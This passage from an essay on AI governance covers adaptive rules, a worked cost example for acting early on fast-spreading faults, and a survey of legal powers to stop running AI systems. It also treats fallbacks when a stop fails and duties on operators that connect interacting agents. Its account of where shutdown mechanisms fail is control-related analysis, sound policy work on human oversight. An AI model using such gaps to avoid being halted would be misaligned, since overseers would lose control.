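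Their second principle is that rules should change as information arrives. The AI Act partly allows this, because the Commission can amend the compute threshold without a new law. Kolt and colleagues note that such mechanisms rarely specify what information should prompt a change. They think this vagueness can be useful, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. But flexible rules can also become weaker. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it postponed the high-risk duties.

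The third principle is to require less evidence before acting when harm could spread quickly. Suppose regulators suspect that a fault is spreading between companies. If they are right, the damage is €1 million today and will double every week. A full investigation takes six weeks, and temporary restrictions that would stop the spread cost €2 million a week. Waiting would allow €63 million of further damage if the suspicion is correct (2⁶ − 1 = 63), while acting now would cost €12 million. The restrictions are worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds

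12 ÷ 63 ≈ 19%

If the damage grew by only €1 million a week, waiting would cost at most €6 million, and it would be better to finish the investigation first.

This is a good argument for treating fast-spreading failures differently, but it depends on the doubling time, which regulators will seldom know at the start. Kolt and colleagues suggest that how connected systems are should be central to the decision, but they leave the actual thresholds to future work. Their example of early evidence is an interim test result showing that a model has dangerous capabilities, so even their complexity-based proposal uses a capability-centred trigger where one is available.

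### Stopping a system and managing without it

Perez asks who may stop a running AI system, and on what evidence. He surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when to restart. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but Perez says such provisions rarely specify who may use it and when.

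He also studied 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents, and they may sometimes have agreed because they made the same mistakes.

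Providing a stop button does not ensure that anyone will use it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. AI agents are harder to stop because several companies may each control part of the system, and halting one part may leave the rest running.

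Perez therefore proposes two layers of law. The first would require companies to maintain a working stop at every point where an agent could be halted. It would also give officials emergency power over the infrastructure agents run on, and give supervisors and independent evaluators access to the evidence they need. The second would prepare for the stop to fail, through redundancy and fallbacks that work without AI. Like Perrow, he regards failure in complex, tightly coupled systems as normal.

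Fallbacks are just as necessary when a stop succeeds. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 had been public for only three days by then, so few people can have relied on it, and it did not return worldwide until 1 July. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for years would disable all of them at once, turning a restriction meant to control a dangerous capability into a common-cause failure.

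A fallback also has to be within what people can do. If the bank normally makes 200,000 payments a day and a clerk can check 400, it would need 500 clerks to replace its agents. With 20 clerks it could release 8,000 a day, so it should decide beforehand which payments matter most and arrange for an employer's whole wage bill to count as one payment.

### Why a law about interactions is hard to write

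Lawmakers have good reason to start with models, because a developer can calculate the computing used in training, test the result and accept responsibility for it. Interactions are much harder to define and measure. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a harmful loop may appear only on an unusually busy day. Responsibility is also difficult to assign because of what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem": the company that makes a model, the one that builds an agent from it and the one that uses the agent each have only part of the information.

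In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that classifying individual systems will fail because companies will redesign products to escape the stricter categories and harm will move to places that regulators do not watch. He recommends mapping how people, organisations and AI systems affect one another, then simulating a new rule before adopting it. Such simulations could help lawmakers avoid mistakes, but they would be a poor basis for fines. A company has to know in advance what the law requires, and its lawyers could dispute every assumption in a simulation.

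DORA avoids much of this difficulty by regulating firms' dependence on suppliers, which is easier to count than interaction. Each firm lists its suppliers, and supervisors can combine the lists to see which suppliers many firms share. Firms must also keep their critical services running regardless of who caused a fault, so they can prepare without first settling who is to blame.

A list of suppliers would not reveal the loop of retries, though, because the loop came from what the agents sent one another. The simplest remedy would be to give whoever connects the agents a duty to test them together before use, limit their retries and be able to halt them all. In the bank's case, the duty would fall on the bank itself. When agents from different firms trade on an exchange, the exchange can take on the duty, as it already does with circuit breakers. Agents that find each other on the open internet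 may have no such operator, in which case a law would have to divide the duty among their owners.
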